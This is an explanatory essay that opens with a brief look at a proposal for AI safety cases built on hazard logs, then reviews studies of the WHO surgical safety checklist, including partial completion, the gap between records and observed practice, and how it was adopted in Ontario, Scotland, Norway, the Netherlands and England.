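Feakins and colleagues object that most safety cases for AI begin too late. A developer trains a model, tests it, and then argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing seriously wrong. They contrast this with aerospace, where aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and testing is only one part of the safety argument. They recommend that AI developers identify hazards before training begins and record what they do about each one until they retire the model.

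This would make it harder to write a safety case as an afterthought, and might lead a company to remove dangerous material from the training data while it still could. But a hazard log is also safety work, and a less careful developer could fill one in without changing its model. Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with an example argument about deception and weapons, but they don't test whether developers who follow it produce safer systems.

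## The surgical safety checklist

Surgery is the best place to measure partial adoption of safety practices, because several hospitals recorded how much of a checklist each team completed and what happened to the patient afterwards. However, a team can tick every box without doing what the checklist describes.

The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidelines for safer surgery in 2008, and researchers turned them into a 19-item checklist. The team goes through it aloud at three pauses:

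- Sign-in comes before the anaesthetic. The team confirms the patient's identity, the operation and the part of the body, and checks for allergies, breathing problems and the risk of heavy bleeding.
- Time-out comes before the first cut. Everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each describe what could go wrong. They also check that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the last hour.
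- Sign-out comes before the patient leaves the room. A nurse confirms that no sponge, needle or instrument is missing and that any specimen has the right label, and the team discusses the patient's recovery.

### The eight-hospital study

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist at eight hospitals in cities as different as Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards, in the same operating rooms. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

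The study had no control group, so other improvements over the same months might have affected the results. The researchers kept the study under a year to make this less likely. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect). The results were similar whether or not a data collector was in the room, but the teams knew about the study either way.

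Even in this study, most hospitals used the checklist incompletely. Haynes and colleagues tracked six basic safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. Teams completed all six for 34% of patients before the checklist and only 57% afterwards. One hospital in a poorer country never completed all six for any patient, yet its complication rate fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, the largest drop of the eight hospitals. Its teams gave antibiotics on time to 96% of patients, up from 30%, and most of the improvement was in wound infections, which antibiotics help to prevent. Partial adoption worked here because the hospital adopted the step that addressed its biggest problem.

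Another hospital, in a rich country, took all six steps for 94% of patients before and after adopting the checklist, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, so the six steps can't explain the drop. Better communication might explain it, since the checklist also required introductions and briefings, but so might the Hawthorne effect.

### Ontario's mandate

In July 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Hospitals claimed to use one in at least 98% of operations from then on. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals during a three-month period before each introduced a checklist and a three-month period afterwards. Adjusted for differences between the patients, the death rate fell from 0.71% to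 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

The study covered more than 200,000 operations, so it would almost certainly have detected improvements as large as those in the eight-hospital study. One explanation is that many Ontario teams did not really use the checklist. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, made this argument in an editorial published with the study, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. The province had not required formal team training, although nearly all the hospitals ran some kind of education programme. Urbach and colleagues accept that poor adherence is possible, but also suggest that earlier studies may have exaggerated the benefit.

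Doctors who had led the Toronto part of the eight-hospital study objected to the Ontario study's methods. In an article published by Longwoods, they worried that the Ontario study would do patients a disservice. They knew the checklist well but were not neutral, because one of them had helped introduce it across Canada.

The Ontario result is more discouraging for complications than for deaths. If the fall in deaths was real, about 64 fewer people died in three months. The data are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase.

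### Evidence of benefit since then

Scotland introduced the checklist between 2008 and 2010 as part of a national patient safety programme, which trained staff, tracked how often each operating theatre used the checklist, and posted charts of the results in the theatre suites. *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland* (Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, 2018) studied 6.8 million hospital admissions with an operation from 2000 to 2014. By 2014 the death rate was 0.46%, compared with the 0.72% expected if the earlier trend had continued. This was a 37% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 18% to 55%.

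Patients who did not have an operation saw no such improvement, so better hospital care in general is a less likely explanation. But the checklist was one part of a wider programme, and Ramsay and colleagues did not measure how well teams used it. They accept that they can't prove the checklist caused the fall. Two of them, Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, had helped to design it.

The Scottish and Ontario results are closer than they look, because death rates fell at a similar pace in both places. Scotland's rate fell by about 0.07 percentage points a year while hospitals were introducing the checklist, and Ontario's fell by 0.06 points between two study periods about nine months apart. Ontario's change could easily be due to chance, whereas Scotland's decline continued for years. A study as short as Ontario's can miss a benefit that builds up slowly.

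Urbach and colleagues had complained that nobody had tested the checklist in a randomised trial. Researchers in Norway then published one, in which surgical units at two hospitals started using the checklist at different times, in random order. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *The Great Checklist Debate* (2015), complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that change was not statistically significant. This trial and the Scottish results make it likely that the checklist prevents complications where hospitals put real work into introducing it. The Ontario results suggest that a reporting requirement alone achieves much less.

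### Full, partial and no completion

Van Klei, Hoff and colleagues (2012) used the records of 25,513 adults who had surgery at a Dutch university hospital before or after it introduced the checklist. They compared the odds of death by how fully the checklist was completed. These odds are the number of patients who died divided by the number who survived. They report odds ratios, and a ratio below 1 means lower odds than among patients treated before the checklist.

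| Checklist | Odds ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fully completed | 0.44 | 0.28 to 0.70 |
| Partly completed | 1.09 | 0.78 to 1.52 |
| Not completed | 1.16 | 0.86 to 1.56 |
| All patients after its introduction | 0.85 | 0.73 to 0.98 |

Completing the full checklist was associated with less than half the odds of death, while partial completion showed no clear reduction. However, the confidence interval for partial completion includes a 22% reduction. The partial group also included teams that had completed anywhere from one to 21 of the hospital's 22 items, so its average could hide a benefit from nearly complete checklists.

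Partial completion also doesn't look worse than none. Patients with partly completed checklists and patients with no checklist both had slightly higher odds of death than patients treated before the checklist was introduced. If half-finished checklists had made teams careless, the partial group would probably have done worse than the group with no checklist, and it did not.

### Which patients get a full checklist

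These comparisons can mislead, mainly because a team rushing to save a dying patient may skip the checklist, and that patient is more likely to die anyway. The table shows how large the problem can be, using invented numbers for a checklist that has no effect. The death rate is 1% for planned operations and 10% for emergencies. Teams complete the checklist in 80% of planned operations and 20% of emergencies.

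| | Planned operations | Emergencies | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full checklist | 6,400 | 400 | 104 | 1.5% |
| Incomplete checklist | 1,600 | 1,600 | 176 | 5.5% |

The useless checklist seems to prevent almost three-quarters of deaths. Death can even be the reason a patient is in the incomplete group, because a patient who dies on the operating table may never reach Sign-out.

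Van Klei and colleagues adjusted for patients' characteristics, other illnesses and type of surgery. Urbach and colleagues quote an odds ratio of 0.23 for full completion from the same study, which is probably the figure before adjustment. If so, adjustment reduced the apparent benefit from 77% to 56%. A more complete adjustment might reduce it further, because hospital records rarely capture everything that makes a surgeon hurry.

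The figure for all patients, 0.85, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on who got a full checklist. It is better evidence that introducing the checklist helped, although other changes at the hospital could have contributed.

### Results from England and Norway

In *Surgical Checklist Implementation Project*, Mayer, Sevdalis and colleagues studied 6,714 patients at five English hospitals in 2010 and 2011, after the checklist had become compulsory. They adjusted for whether the operation was an emergency and for each patient's predicted risk, based on measures such as blood pressure and the severity of the operation. The odds ratios compare each group with patients who had no checklist.

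| Pauses completed | Patients | Complications | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 220 | 16.9% | 1 |
| One | 270 | 15.2% | 0.98 (0.58 to 1.67) |
| Two | 2,052 | 13.6% | 0.83 (0.55 to 1.26) |
| Three | 4,172 | 9.7% | 0.57 (0.37 to 0.87) |

Complications became less common with each extra pause, as one would expect if partial use gave partial protection. Only the result for all three pauses is statistically significant, but the comparison group, at 220 patients, was too small for the study to detect a modest benefit from one or two pauses. Deaths showed no such pattern, though there were only 59.

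The gap between completing two pauses and completing all three is suspiciously large. Teams that completed two nearly always did Sign-in and Time-out and skipped Sign-out, which happens when the operation is over. Sign-out can catch a missing sponge or improve the plan for recovery, but it can hardly undo an infection that began an hour earlier. Mayer and colleagues think Sign-out played a critical role, but they also acknowledge that completing the checklist may partly be a sign of a team that already took safety seriously. That seems at least as good an explanation for the gap.

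HMP Global Learning Network describes a similar result for SURPASS, a longer checklist that covers a patient's whole hospital stay. When staff completed more than the median of 80% of its items, there were 7.1 complications per 100 patients, compared with 11.7 when they completed fewer. Many checklists in the better group were incomplete, so a team may not need to finish every item to benefit. As with the earlier result, though, more careful teams may complete more of the checklist and also have fewer complications for other reasons.

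*Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues, 2019) examined how the checklist might improve outcomes at one of the Norwegian trial hospitals. Where teams used all three parts, wound infections fell from 7.4% to 3.6%. The share of patients who got antibiotics before the first cut rose from 54.5% to 63.1%, and the use of warming blankets rose from 35.3% to 42.4%. Both measures were associated with fewer infections. But if the study's estimates of their effects are right, increases this small would reduce infections by only about an eighth. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as better teamwork or differences between the teams that used all three parts and those that didn't.

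### What records say and what teams do

All of these comparisons depend on accurate records, and researchers who watched operations found that records can be badly wrong. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* used video of 45 planned gynaecological operations from 2021. Teams had completed 89% of the checklist's items according to the medical records, but only 47% according to the video. They always started Sign-in and Time-out, but on average only about three-quarters of the people in the room paused.

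Other studies have found the same kind of gap. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 26 studies, reports that teams started the checklist in more than 90% of operations, but the share they were observed to complete varied widely. They did Sign-out properly less than half the time. Hospitals in Colorado had reported that using a checklist was standard practice. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) sent trained observers to ten of these hospitals and found from 854 observations that compliance fell short.

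Ontario's figure of 98% is weak evidence of what happened in its operating rooms. Someone at each hospital, often a nurse, decided whether a team had completed the checklist. The province published the result under the hospital's name, and nobody had much reason to record a failure.

The gap also affects the studies of completion. If the Dutch and English records overstated completion as much as those in the video study, many of the "full" checklists were partial, and partial use may have helped more than the Dutch and English results suggest. But the video study covered only 45 operations in one room, too few to correct the data from other studies. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), a systematic review, found little research on how teams complete the checklist or how this relates to its effect.

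### Whether staff became less vigilant

Mayer and colleagues mention that the checklist could become a ritual that gives a team "a false sense of security". The best direct test would be to see whether staff stop making their own checks once they have a checklist. None of the studies above did this, but two report results that could be read as a warning.

In the eight-hospital study, patients likely to lose a lot of blood were supposed to have extra intravenous lines before surgery. The checklist covers this risk, yet the share of these patients who had the lines fell at six of the eight hospitals after they introduced it, at one from 96% to 84%. But the study included only 953 such patients, and the overall share rose slightly, so the declines may well be due to chance.

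In Ontario, the odds of a complication among patients who went home the same day were 2.55 times as high after hospitals introduced checklists. This could be because staff became less vigilant or because they recorded complications better, and there was no similar rise among patients who stayed in hospital. Of the 101 hospitals, three had significantly more complications afterwards and six had significantly fewer. Chance alone would produce two or three in each direction.

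In the review of 26 studies, however, staff generally thought the checklist had improved teamwork and made them more aware of possible harm. This is weak evidence, because people who have become complacent are unlikely to notice.

### Partial use and deliberate neglect

The evidence for partial use is strongest when the completed steps address a common, preventable problem, as antibiotics did at the hospital that never took all six steps. The evidence is too imprecise to show how much a half-finished checklist helps on average, but there is little sign that it is worse than using no checklist.

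These findings apply to teams that were mostly trying to keep their patients alive. Mayer and colleagues suspected that teams skipped Sign-out because the anaesthetist wanted to wake the patient and the others had to prepare for the next operation. A hurried team still has trained staff and many other safety routines, which can make up for a missed item. A hospital that adopted the checklist only to satisfy a ministry might benefit much less, yet its records could look just as good. No study here separated such hospitals from the rest, so we can't use the results to estimate what partial adoption does when managers don't care whether it works.

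Surgery also provides almost no evidence about exposure. People have operations because they are ill, and a checklist is unlikely to lead many more of them to have one. The Ontario hospitals performed about 3% fewer operations in the period after they introduced the checklist than in the period before.
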